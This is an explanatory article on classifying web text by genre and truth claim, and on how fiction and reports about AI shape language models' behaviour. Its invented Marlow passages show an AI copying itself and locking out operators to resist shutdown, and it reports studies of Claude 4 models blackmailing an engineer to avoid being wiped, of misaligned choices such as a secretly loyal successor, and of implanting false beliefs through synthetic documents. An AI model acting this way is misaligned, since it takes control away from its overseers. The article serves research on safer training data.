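# Telling Fiction, Speculation and Factual Reporting Apart in Web-Scale Genre Classification

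## What a genre classifier does and what it must tell apart

A genre classifier is a program that uses the words in a document to identify what kind of text it is, such as a news report, short story, recipe, review or forum thread. Engineers run these programs over web crawls, which are huge collections of pages, most of them not labeled by genre. Writing about artificial intelligence is hard to classify because people present the same events as fiction, argument, forecast and news. The five passages below are all invented, and all describe an AI system named Marlow resisting shutdown in the same event.

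A fan-fiction scene:

> Marlow felt the shutdown order arrive at ten past three. Not yet, it thought. By the time Dana reached the server room it had copied itself to a machine in Rotterdam and locked every operator out.

A thought experiment in an essay:

> Suppose operators order Marlow, an AI system, to shut down. Marlow copies itself to another server and locks the operators out, because it cannot finish its task while it is off. Nobody told it to stay on, so where did the wish to survive come from?

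A forecast scenario:

> At 3:10 a.m. one day in March 2029, the operators order Marlow to shut down. It copies itself to a server in Rotterdam and locks them out. The company takes nine hours to regain control and tells no regulator until May.

A newspaper report:

> ROTTERDAM, March 9 — An AI system copied itself to a second server and locked out its operators on Tuesday after they ordered it to shut down, the company that runs it said. Engineers regained control of the system, Marlow, nine hours later.

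An opinion column:

> Marlow copied itself to a second server and locked out its operators when they ordered it to shut down. They needed nine hours to get it back. The company calls that a glitch, but I see it as a reason to keep Marlow off for good.

A program that sorted by topic could reasonably group all five together. They differ in their truth claim, which is whether a text presents its events as things that happened, things that may happen, suppositions made for argument, or inventions.

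The philosopher John Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, compared a *New York Times* report about President Nixon's tax plans with the opening of an Iris Murdoch novel. Almost every word in both is literal. But the reporter, by asserting something, commits herself to its truth, to having evidence for it and to believing it, and Murdoch makes none of these commitments. Searle tests what an author is committed to by asking what would count as a mistake. The reporter made a mistake if Nixon never existed, but Murdoch made none even if her lieutenant never existed. The same test separates most of the Marlow passages.

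| Passage | What the author asks the reader to accept | What would show a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Fan-fiction scene | Nothing about the real world | No fact about real AI systems |
| Thought experiment | The case, for as long as the argument lasts | A conclusion that does not follow |
| Scenario | That something like this may happen | Good grounds for thinking it could not |
| News report | That this happened on that Tuesday | No such event |
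| Opinion column | That this happened, and that Marlow should stay off | No such event, or a bad argument |

The report and the column make the same claim about the event and differ only in purpose. The scenario is harder to classify because its sentences are flat statements with dates. Only the year 2029 shows that it is a forecast, and only to a reader who knows the current year. In June 2029, the same four sentences could be read as a chronicle.

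### Register and genre

A register is a variety of text defined by its situation and purpose, such as a news report or a short story. The term comes from corpus linguistics, the study of language through large collections of text, where some linguists distinguish register from genre. Biber, Egbert and Davies explain in a footnote to *Exploring the composition of the searchable web* that the typical features of a register occur throughout a text because they serve its purpose, while the features of a genre are there by convention. The Marlow news report uses past-tense verbs to tell what happened, which is a register feature, and opens with the city in capitals, a newspaper convention it could drop and still inform its readers just as well.

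The distinction between genre and register blurs when people sort web pages, because ordinary users can go by both sorts of feature, as Biber and colleagues concede. In *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning*, Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues (2024) trace genre to discourse analysis and register to corpus linguistics. They also note that work on automatic classification often uses the words interchangeably and that the difference has not been crucial there. The two words therefore mean the same thing below.

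In *Automatic Detection of Text Genre*, Kessler, Nunberg and Schütze define a genre as a widely recognised class of texts with a common purpose, provided that the purpose shows in the form and that the class can take new members. Genre is separate from topic, since someone looking for accounts of the storming of the Bastille might want novels or histories. Persuasive writing as a whole doesn't meet the definition, because sermons, advertisements and editorials have no form in common. The sermons of John Donne don't meet it either, because nobody can add to them. According to *Conventions and Mutual Expectations* (2022), a chapter on web genres, form without purpose is not enough either. For example, a cluster of pages with unusually short sentences is not a genre until someone can explain what the short sentences are for.

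Print readers can use the publication to identify a text's genre, because news stories appear in newspapers and recipes in cookbooks. Biber and colleagues observe that web pages often have few such outward signs, and preparing a corpus can remove more of them. The software behind HPLT, a large multilingual web corpus, strips out whatever does not belong to a page's main text. If the only sign that the Marlow scene is fan fiction is the archive's name at the top of the page, that sign may well be gone before the page reaches a classifier.

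### Kind of text, truth claim and truth

People easily run together three questions about a page:

- What kind of text is this?
- What truth claim does it make?
- Is the claim true?

A genre classifier answers the question about the kind of text, with some rate of error.

A genre classifier gives only evidence about whether a page presents its content as true. A page that scores high as a news report very probably asserts that its events happened, but genres and truth claims do not correspond one to one. Biber and colleagues put news reports, short stories and novels in one general class for texts that narrate events. Kuzman and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT: Beginning of an End of Manual Linguistic Data Annotation?*, use a "News" label that includes reports of upcoming events, so the label does not establish that the events have happened.

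Searle raised the deeper objection that no syntactic or semantic property identifies a text as fiction, because whether it is fiction depends on the author's intention. A novelist could print the Marlow news report word for word as the first page of a thriller, and there it would be fiction.

Searle's claim does not rule out a genre classifier, which needs fictional and factual texts to differ only as a general rule. Jean-Marie Schaeffer, in the handbook entry *Fictional vs. Factual Narration*, takes Searle to mean that the marks of fiction are neither necessary nor sufficient, which leaves room for such a difference. In the Marlow scene, the best clue is "Not yet, it thought", since novelists routinely narrate from inside a character's mind and reporters seldom can.

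An old experiment supports this. Kessler and colleagues used 55 simple cues, such as punctuation counts, terms of address and words for dates, to sort texts from the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of printed American English. They trained on 402 texts and tested on 97. One of their statistical models labelled 83% of the 18 press reports in the test correctly and the rest as editorials or general nonfiction, never as fiction. Eighteen texts is a tiny sample, though, and the researchers had dropped texts that did not fall clearly into one class, which is not possible with the open web.

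Philosophers still disagree about whether a fiction writer is pretending to assert things or inviting readers to make believe, and Bergman and Franzén argue that neither view is satisfactory. Someone labelling web pages can leave most of this dispute open, since on both views the writer is not asserting the story as fact. But they do need to know whether the author's intention matters. Kendall Walton, whose objection Schaeffer discusses, holds that a text is fiction if it functions as a prop in a game of make-believe, whatever its author intended. Suppose someone pastes the Marlow scene into a forum with no heading and readers take it for a leak. The author intended it as fiction, but the forum's readers don't use it that way, so whoever writes the labelling instructions has to choose whether intention or use decides the label. In practice the labels record what readers took a page to be,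 because labellers can see the page but not the author's intention.

The classifier cannot tell whether the claim is true. Suppose a hoaxer wrote the Marlow news report, word for word, and the events never happened. The classifier would receive the same words, so it would have to return the same scores. "News report" would still be the right label, because it covers false reports as well as true ones. According to Schaeffer, the facts determine whether a factual narrative is true. To find out what happened at Marlow, somebody has to check sources outside the text, such as the company, other reporters or the server logs.

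A fiction label does not mean that everything in the text is false. Searle notes that the Sherlock Holmes stories are set in the real London, and he counts the opening line of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, about happy and unhappy families, as a genuine assertion.

### From a page to a set of labels

TurkuNLP's *Web register classification (English model)* is a good example of how current classifiers work. The research group TurkuNLP, in Finland, started from XLM-RoBERTa-large, a language model that had already learned general patterns from web text in 100 languages. The group then trained it further on CORE, about 48,000 web pages that people had labelled by register. During this training a program compares the model's scores with the human labels and adjusts the model to shrink the difference. After that, a new page goes through these steps:

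1. Software removes menus, advertisements and page code, and keeps the text.
2. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps the first 512.
3. The model computes one number, *z*, for each label.
4. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns each number into a score between 0 and 1. A *z* of 2 becomes 0.88, and a *z* of −0.8 becomes 0.31.
5. The program assigns every label whose score is above a set value, the threshold.

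Suppose the opinion column about Marlow scores 0.88 for Opinion, 0.47 for Narrative, 0.31 for News report and close to zero for the rest. At a threshold of 0.40 it receives two labels, Opinion and Narrative, which makes it a hybrid document, but at 0.50 it receives only Opinion. Users can easily apply the wrong threshold, because TurkuNLP lists 0.40 as the best one for English but the sample code on the same page sets 0.5.

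The scores in the example add up to more than 1 because in multi-label classification the program decides each label separately, so a page may receive several labels or none. Burchell and colleagues (2025), in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, ran a multilingual classifier of the same family over their corpus. With a threshold of 0.4, 23.6% of the English documents received more than one label and 2.5% received none. They published the scores along with the labels so that users can set their own threshold.

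Henriksson and colleagues give a median length of around 800 tokens for the English pages in CORE, so cutting the input at 512 tokens removes the end of most of them. A line at the end of a long scenario explaining that none of it has happened would have no effect on the page's labels.

### Precision, recall and F1

Take 1,000 pages about AI, of which 100 really are news reports. A classifier assigns the label News report to 80 pages and is right about 60 of them. Its precision, the share of assigned labels that are right, is 60/80, or 0.75. Its recall, the share of true cases found, is 60/100, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

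F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

If the threshold is lowered, the classifier labels 125 pages as news, 75 of them correctly. Precision falls to 0.60, recall rises to 0.75, and F1 is 0.67 again. The number of pages wrongly labelled as news rises from 20 to 50, while the number of missed news pages falls from 40 to 25. The higher threshold would probably suit someone collecting incident reports (texts stating that an AI system actually did something harmful or unexpected at a given time and place), while the lower one would suit someone who wants to set aside every possible news page for a human check. F1 is the same at both thresholds, so it can't be used to choose between them, but developers usually tune for it. Henriksson and colleagues, for example, tried thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7 and kept whichever gave the best F1.

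F1 can also be averaged across labels in two ways. Micro F1 pools all the decisions, so common classes dominate it. Macro F1 averages the scores of the individual classes, giving each equal weight. TurkuNLP reports a micro F1 of 0.74 for its English model across all labels. Henriksson and colleagues tested an English-only classifier of the same type and found a micro F1 of 0.74 and a macro F1 of 0.69. The macro score was lower because the classifier did worse on small classes. For a rare kind of text, the score for that class alone is more useful than either average.

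People who prepare training data want these labels because web corpora usually don't record text type, which makes it hard to control what a model learns from. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on one register at a time and found large differences on standard benchmarks. Models trained on news scored surprisingly badly, and those trained on opinion surprisingly well. A model trained on text about AI may also pick up its picture of how AI systems behave from scenes like Marlow's as well as from reports.

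## What a model learns about AI from stories and from reports

Genre labels are worth the work of producing them only if stories and reports teach a model different things, or if an engineer gains something by treating them differently. Suppose a model trains on the Marlow scene and the Marlow news report during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from a very large corpus. It could learn a fact from them, namely that an AI system called Marlow copied itself to another server. It could also learn a disposition, which is a tendency to act in a certain way, in this case to look for a way around a shutdown order.

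Researchers test whether a model has learned a fact by asking questions whose answers depend on it, and they test for a disposition by putting the model in a situation and recording what it does. A model can have either without the other. For example, it could describe Marlow's escape accurately and still accept every shutdown order, or resist shutdown without having encountered the name Marlow.

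A fiction label is plainly relevant to the facts a model learns, because it marks text whose author doesn't claim the events happened. It is less obviously relevant to how the model learns to behave, because people pick up ideas about how to behave from novels they know are invented, and a model might do something similar.

### How writing about AI changes a model's behaviour

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compares four language models whose training data differed only in its content about AI. Each model has 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, so it is much less capable than the best current systems. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, better text in a stage called midtraining.

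- The unfiltered model trained on the web text as it came.
- The filtered model trained on the same text after a blocklist had removed most of the documents about AI.
- The misalignment model trained on the unfiltered text plus machine-written documents in which AI systems misbehave, which made up about 1% of the tokens.
- The alignment model trained on the unfiltered text plus the same proportion of documents in which AI systems behave well.

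The blocklist caught general discussion of AI and negative mentions of nonhuman intelligent beings, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. The researchers replaced the flagged data with repeats of documents they had kept, so that the corpus stayed the same size.

They then had Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial language model, write 4,174 test questions from blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. One action would help the AI stay in operation or gain power but is misaligned, meaning that it goes against what the people responsible for the AI want. In one question from the scenario *AI 2027*, the model must design its own successor, which can be loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the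 model's own. The researchers put every question in four formats, each with the answers in both orders, because small models often favour the answer in one position.

The researchers generated thousands of machine-written documents for each of the 2,671 test questions drawn from articles and similar sources. In each document, an AI faces a situation similar to the one in the question, chooses one action and explains why it avoided the other. The researchers generated none for the 1,503 questions drawn from textbooks, so results on those questions show whether the effect extends to situations the documents don't cover.

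| Model | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after post-training | Textbook questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misalignment documents added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Alignment documents added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The percentages are the share of answers that chose the misaligned action. Good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. Bad examples raised the rate by six percentage points on the questions they matched and had no effect on the others.

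Post-training teaches a model to hold conversations and follow instructions. All four models had the same post-training, with about 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. For the figures in the table, the researchers also told each model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The alignment model kept its lead. Oddly, the misalignment model did better than the unfiltered one, and Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. It would be a mistake to rely on this, because the timing of the exposure matters. When the researchers added the misaligned documents only during midtraining, the model chose the misaligned action 67% of the time before post-training and still chose it 42% of the time afterwards.

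The researchers trained each model only once, at about $35,000 a run. They also tested the models by having them pick one of two written options, which is very different from acting as an agent. Still, the drop from 40% to 6% on questions with no matching documents is hard to attribute to chance.

None of this isolates the effect of genre. The blocklist filters by topic and would probably have removed all five Marlow passages. The machine-written documents mixed research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and textbook chapters with science fiction and film plots. So the fall from 45% to 31% is evidence that writing about AI affects how a model acts, but we can't tell from the experiment how much of the effect came from fiction such as stories about HAL 9000 and how much came from safety researchers describing what they fear.

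The same team came closer to comparing genres in a side experiment on filtered data. They wrote two sets of stories about good AIs and replaced the usual midtraining documents with each set in turn. One set was 5,219 pieces of public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. The other was 28,872 stories about a virtuous entity identified by a special marker instead of a name. Both sets were much worse than the targeted documents at reducing misaligned choices.

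The two kinds of text also differed in content, so the result doesn't show that models learn less from fiction. The targeted documents described the same situations as the test, and nearly every sentence was about what the AI did. The rewritten novels averaged about 169,000 tokens, much of which went to plot and scenery. When told that it was the marked entity, however, the model trained on the marker stories chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered model. What it had learned about that character seems to have stayed partly tied to the character.

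### Stories as training material

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had better results with fiction. In one of its staged tests, Claude works as an AI agent with access to a company's email. It learns that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Some Claude 4 models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle called off the wipe.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to reduce such behaviour with synthetic document finetuning, further training on machine-written documents that resemble pretraining text. In one experiment, they gave a model Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should think and behave, and prompted it to write stories about a superintelligent AI that lived up to the constitution. The 14 million tokens of stories were clearly fictional and were not about blackmail. A model trained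 on these stories and then on ordinary chat transcripts misbehaved significantly less in the staged tests than one trained without the stories.

A later experiment used about 12,000 stories (roughly 30 million tokens), many of them about ordinary but difficult conversations with users. The researchers wrote the stories to show an AI with good "mental health", one that sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm. They mixed the stories with non-fiction documents about the constitution. The mixture reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone.

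The best-known figure from this work, a fall in the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, comes from stories and constitution documents together, so the fall can't be attributed to the stories alone. Some of the gain from adding stories may also come simply from adding more text. In a separate comparison, the blackmail rate kept falling as the researchers enlarged the document collection, up to 350 million tokens.

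Kutasov and colleagues used stories because a narrator can give a character's reasons and feelings as well as its actions. They had already found that training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant simply avoided the bad action cut misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, while transcripts in which it also reasoned about its values cut it to about 3%. "Not yet, it thought" is the best clue that the Marlow scene is fiction, and it is also the kind of sentence that might teach a model why an AI would resist shutdown. But the team says it is uncertain what makes the stories work, and that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

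They also propose an explanation for the original blackmail, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the measured fall. According to them, Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of chat and didn't cover work as an agent. In the test, they argue, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI in pretraining, "most likely" from science fiction. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, which suggests that it was drawing on a general idea of AI characters. They also found that stories about good AIs reduced the misbehaviour.

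Both findings fit the explanation, but neither shows that science fiction is the source. Good stories could help regardless of what caused the problem, and a model could get a general idea of AI just as well from news reports, forum arguments and papers about AI risk. A direct test would remove science fiction about AI from the pretraining data, keep other writing about AI, and run the blackmail test again. This would require a classifier that can tell the science fiction from the other writing.

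Stories that don't contain an AI can still affect how an AI behaves. *Story Imprinting* (2026) finetuned the language model GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person gives another advice. In 100 of the stories, the person asking for help turns rude, and the helper responds with advice that sounds friendly but is subtly harmful. In ordinary conversations on subjects that did not appear in the stories, the finetuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations when the user was rude and in none when the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

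Another experiment in *Story Imprinting* concerned preferences that characters never state. The researchers generated dialogues in which a helper gives good advice about spreadsheets or comforts someone in distress, and then had a model add narration. In one version, the helper's fingers rest happily on the keyboard when spreadsheets come up, and in another they stop in mid-stroke. When asked to choose between the two kinds of task, a model trained on the first version picked spreadsheets 66% of the time, compared with 16% for a model trained on the second and 43% for one trained on neutral narration.

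When helpful and dismissive characters had different odd habits, such as bringing up bees or crows, the model adopted the helpful character's habit in about 50% of tests and the dismissive character's in about 10%. The researchers think this is because the helpful characters are more like the assistant that the model normally plays.

The stories were short, machine-written texts with hardly any plot, and in most of the experiments the model learned to produce them when asked for a story. Ordinary novels in a pretraining corpus may work differently, although the researchers saw much the same preference for similar characters in a model trained on the stories as plain documents. If the result carries over, a filter for text about AI would miss some of the stories that shape how an AI behaves. A fiction label would identify them, but it wouldn't show whether the helpful character gives good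 or bad advice.

### Whether a warning prevents belief

With facts, it seems reasonable to hope that a notice would help. If the Marlow scene began with the words "This is fiction", the model might learn what fan fiction is like without concluding that Marlow exists. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested something similar with documents openly marked as false.

The researchers began with a false claim and wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. A language model turned that description into documents such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks. The researchers then finetuned Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available chat model, on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They sorted the claims into four classes by how plausible a model would find them before the finetuning.

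| Class | Example of a false claim | What stands against it |
|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Some training data, but no basic knowledge |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on closer inspection |
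| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science |

Without any warning, the method usually made models act as if they believed the implanted claims. One model, trained to think that cakes bake at 450 °F rather than 350 °F, had to do tasks such as writing the code for a smart oven. Models generally used the claims in such tasks and defended them when a second model argued against them. The method worked less well for the egregious claims. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

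The next versions of the documents carried warnings. In one, every document opened with a line saying that it was synthetic and that someone had put it into the training data to make models believe something false. A longer warning also summarised the false story and identified the parts that were wrong. A third called the document a fake from "Makebelievistan". The warnings weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others. When asked, the models could easily recognise the documents with warnings as false. Either they did not use that ability during training, or using it did not stop them from absorbing the claims.

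Telling a model to pretend worked better at keeping it from believing false claims. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that opened with an instruction to pretend that a set of false claims was true. When they removed the instruction after training, the model didn't believe the claims. The researchers suspect that training had changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers. Putting a similar instruction at the top of documents also reduced belief, but didn't reliably prevent it.

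It is unclear which of these results applies to fiction. The documents in the warning experiments were written as if true, with a denial attached, whereas a short story isn't presented as true at all. If fiction writers are pretending to assert things, a story might be more like the pretence experiment. But web pages rarely include an instruction to pretend, and an AI system copying itself to another server is far less absurd than a false law of gravity. A single line reading "This is fiction" above the Marlow scene could well have no effect on what the model treats as true.

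Findings on whether signs of reliability affect what models learn are also mixed. Slocum and colleagues cite *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that models favour trustworthy-looking sources when training texts conflict. In their own experiments, however, the credibility of the people behind a claim had little effect on whether the model treated it as true. This may be because their training documents all supported the same claim, so the model had no conflicting source to favour. The open web does contain conflicting sources. If it includes both the Marlow story and a careful report that no AI system has ever escaped in this way, a model might give the report more weight, but only if something in the text shows which of the two is the report.

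The form of a text also affects how well a model learns the facts in it. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) invented 100 events and had a language model write each one up as news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They finetuned several models on ordinary web text with these documents mixed in at a rate of 5%, then tested the models with multiple-choice questions about the events. Accuracy rose, and larger models gained more. The smallest gain came from training on structured lists of the same facts instead of the varied documents, even though the models had almost memorised the lists.

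The dataset's documents present invented events as real, which makes them closer in genre to hoaxes. Despite the dataset's name, a literary critic would call hardly any of them fiction. Accuracy also rose, though slightly less, on questions about invented events that the researchers had kept out of training. Some of the improvement must therefore come from learning what this sort of document tends to contain, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues could not separate that from learning the individual facts.

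To isolate genre, a researcher would have to write up one set of events, such as Marlow's escape, as stories and as reports with the same details and length. The researcher would then train a separate copy of a model on each version and test both copies for the fact and for the disposition. None of these experiments did that, though several held part of the content fixed. *FictionalQA* varied the style of factual documents about the same events, and Slocum and colleagues varied the warning. Kutasov and colleagues converted documents about Claude's constitution into chats and found that the documents taught the facts better.

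### Removing, reweighting and tagging

Engineers can use genre labels to remove documents, change how often each genre appears in training, or keep the documents and tell the model their genre.

Removal is the simplest option and the only one that reliably keeps a model from learning something from a document, but its success depends on the classifier. Suppose 250 of 6,000 documents about AI are stories in which an AI does harm, and a classifier finds these stories with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.60. It flags 200 documents, of which 150 are harmful stories and 50 are not. The other 100 harmful stories stay in and make up 1.7% of the remaining documents. In *Story Imprinting*, the same proportion of harmful stories changed GPT-4.1's behaviour. Finetuning on a few thousand stories is much more concentrated than pretraining, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that removing most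 of the stories might not remove most of their influence.

Removing documents by genre would also remove helpful material. The stories that Anthropic used to reduce blackmail are fiction, and so are the stories that made GPT-4.1 give harmful advice. Tice and colleagues found removal less effective than adding good examples, possibly because a model that has seen few examples of AI in high-stakes situations has had little chance to learn what a good choice looks like. After they added good examples, filtering made only a small further difference before post-training, reducing misaligned choices on the article questions from 9% to 4%. For someone worried about a model's dispositions, labeling how the AI in a document behaves would probably be more useful than labeling whether the document is fiction.

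Reweighting keeps all the documents but changes their proportions. The best evidence on reweighting by register comes from Myntti and colleagues, whose models did badly when trained only on news and well when trained only on opinion. They trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens each and averaged the scores on nine standard benchmarks. No model trained on one main register beat a model trained on the full mixture, but a model trained on hybrid documents, labelled as both instructions and informational description, did.

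Combinations did better still. A mix of those hybrids with equal shares of instructions and of descriptions of things or people outperformed the full mixture. Adding opinion improved the results a lot further. Then adding narrative lowered the average slightly, and adding forum discussion and speech lowered it considerably more.

The average score doesn't show which tasks each register helps with. Training on narrative helped with questions about social situations but left the model barely above chance on hard science questions. News did poorly overall but helped on a broad test of academic knowledge, perhaps because newspapers cover politics, business and science. An engineer who doubled the share of opinion because of its average score would also double the share of opinion columns about AI, and none of the nine benchmarks would measure what the model learned about AI from those columns.

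These results also provide little evidence about fiction, because the narrative register contains news and blogs as well as stories, and Myntti and colleagues did not train a model on short stories alone. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) describes a more direct comparison. The researchers trained two versions of BERT, an older model that learns by predicting hidden words, on 2 billion words each, and varied only whether the data included fiction. On Wikipedia articles, the version trained with fiction predicted 63% of the hidden words correctly, and the other version 65%. But fiction improved predictions in language about people, including who they are and how they persist through a text. Removing fiction might therefore make a model somewhat worse at handling descriptions of people, though the two-point difference on Wikipedia is small and comes from an old model, so it is a weak basis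 for a policy.

Tagging leaves every document in place and puts a description in front of it. For example, the developers of *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a released language model, gave each training text a line of metadata stating its type of content, such as code, book, paper or web, along with its language, domain and source. If M is the metadata and x the document, the model trains on the joined sequence s = [M; x], and the quantity that training reduces is

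L = −Σ log P(sₜ | s₍<ₜ₎)

Here sₜ is the token at position t and s₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it, so the model conditions each prediction on the metadata. At first the sum covers every token, including those in M. Later in training the developers left the metadata tokens out of the sum, so the model still received the metadata as input but was trained only to predict the document. Their type labels would not help much with Marlow, since all five passages could be labeled "web".

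Most work on tagging aims to make models learn faster. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), the researchers put the web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. They left it off for the last 10% because models trained only with such tags did worse without them. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compares full web addresses with quality scores and with labels for topic and format. The model's predictions of its training text improved faster when the address came first. A web address often indicates genre too. If software strips the name of a fan-fiction archive from the top of the Marlow scene, the name may survive in the address.

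Detailed metadata seems to help training more than coarse labels do. In the experiments of *Beyond URLs* (2025), a model trained with fine-grained metadata needed 60 billion tokens to reach the performance that normally took 100 billion, while coarse labels made no noticeable difference. A tag with only the values "fiction" and "non-fiction" is about as coarse as a label can be. Even useful tags don't help with every task. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which used artificial languages with known rules, reports gains on tasks with long prompts but not on tasks with short ones.

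The closest evidence on whether a model can learn from fiction without taking it as fact comes from a detail of Slocum and colleagues' method. They put a short tag before each false document, excluded the tag from the training loss, and mixed in ordinary web pages. Without the tags and web pages, the model kept bringing up the implanted claim in answers to unrelated questions. With them, it largely stopped, but it still treated the claim as true when asked about it. So a tag can affect when a model mentions a claim without affecting whether it treats the claim as true.

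If genre-tagged training ended with a stretch without tags, like the last 10% in the web-domain experiments, the model would see untagged stories about AI just before training finished. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, documents added late had the largest effect on the model before post-training. An engineer could reasonably leave fiction about AI out of that last stretch while keeping it in the rest of training.

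## Choosing the labels and having people apply them

Removing, reweighting or tagging documents by genre requires a list of genres and a set of pages that people have sorted into them. A classifier trained on those pages cannot make a distinction that the list leaves out, and it learns the labellers' habits along with their judgments. The lists in common use define news similarly but differ widely on fiction and opinion, and none has a category for imagined futures.

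### How CORE was made

For most earlier collections of web genres, researchers listed the genres first and then looked for pages that fitted them. Biber and colleagues started from the pages because they wanted to know what the web contained. In November and December 2012 they ran Google searches on very common three-word sequences, such as "is not the" and "and from the", and saved 800 to 1,000 links for each. These phrases occur in writing on any subject, so the searches favoured no particular topic, though Google's ranking still had some influence on the results.

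They drew 53,424 pages at random from the resulting 1.8 million, leaving out any with fewer than 75 words. When they downloaded these seven months later, 3,713 had disappeared. Another 1,140 were mostly pictures, which left 48,571.

The pages therefore predate ChatGPT by ten years, as does anything in them about AI. *Register identification from the unrestricted open Web* (Laippala, Rönnqvist and colleagues, 2022), the paper that released the corpus, notes that it also has no social media. CORE therefore gives a classifier no training examples of a story like Marlow's spreading on a social network.

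In pilot studies, Biber and colleagues asked ordinary web users to name the register of a page outright, and agreement fell below 50% in some cases. They switched to a decision tree, which breaks the choice into easier questions:

1. Did the text begin as speech or as writing?
2. If it began as writing, is it a discussion among several people, or the work of one author or a team?
3. If it has an author or a team, is its purpose to narrate events, describe or explain information, express an opinion, use facts to persuade, give instructions, or express something in lyrics?
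4. Which subregister fits best within that answer?

The first three questions lead to eight main registers: Spoken, Interactive Discussion, Narrative, Informational Description, Opinion, Informational Persuasion, How-to and Lyrical. The researchers hired 908 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker took a seven-minute tutorial and coded a practice page, then earned 11 cents per page. Four workers coded each page independently.

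The tree has no question about whether the events happened. Coders answer "narrate events" for both news reports and short stories, and their answers differ only at the last step. Coders also opened the live web page, with its site name and layout, but the classifier receives only the text, so some labels may depend on clues it doesn't have.

### From four votes to a label

Laippala and colleagues kept a label when at least two of the four coders had chosen it, and they applied this rule separately to main registers and subregisters.

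| Coder | Main register | Subregister |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrative | News report |
| Second | Narrative | Personal blog |
| Third | Opinion | Opinion blog |
| Fourth | Opinion | Opinion blog |

Narrative and Opinion have two votes each, so the page gets both labels and counts as a hybrid document. It also gets the label Opinion blog, which has two votes, but not News report or Personal blog, which have one each.

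A single vote can change this result. If the second coder had chosen Opinion, the page would have been labeled only Opinion. If the fourth coder had instead taken the column for a newspaper editorial, which falls under Informational Persuasion in CORE, only Narrative would have had two votes. The page would then have been labeled only Narrative, even though half the coders thought its purpose was to argue.

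Votes split two, one and one on 17.5% of pages and evenly on 11.7%. Biber and colleagues treat both patterns as hybrids, but under the two-vote rule a two-one-one split leaves the page with one main label. A page labelled only Narrative in the released corpus may therefore have had two, three or four votes for Narrative. Anyone collecting new labels should publish the individual votes, since nobody can recover them from the final label.

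### Where writing about AI falls

Full CORE includes Short story as a subregister of Narrative. Biber and colleagues also counted novels separately, though the released list has no class for them. At least three coders agreed on Short story for 117 pages and on Novel for 32, which together make up 0.3% of the corpus. This gives a classifier very few examples of fiction to learn from, especially since some must be held out for testing.

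Most later work uses a shorter list. The simplified CORE scheme of Henriksson and colleagues has 25 classes (nine main registers and 16 subregisters) and leaves out classes that were rare or hard to define. It keeps recipes and encyclopedia articles, which are also rare, because their language is distinctive. It drops Short story and leaves Narrative with only three subregisters (News report, Sports report and Narrative blog), so a short story receives only the label Narrative.

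Most pages that the simplified scheme labels only as Narrative are probably not fiction. The scheme removed the separate classes for short stories and novels, but it also removed those for historical articles, biographies, magazine articles, obituaries and memoirs. In the original counts, 263 pages had a clear majority for one of these last five classes, against 149 for short stories and novels. Another 2,502 Narrative pages had no majority for any subregister.

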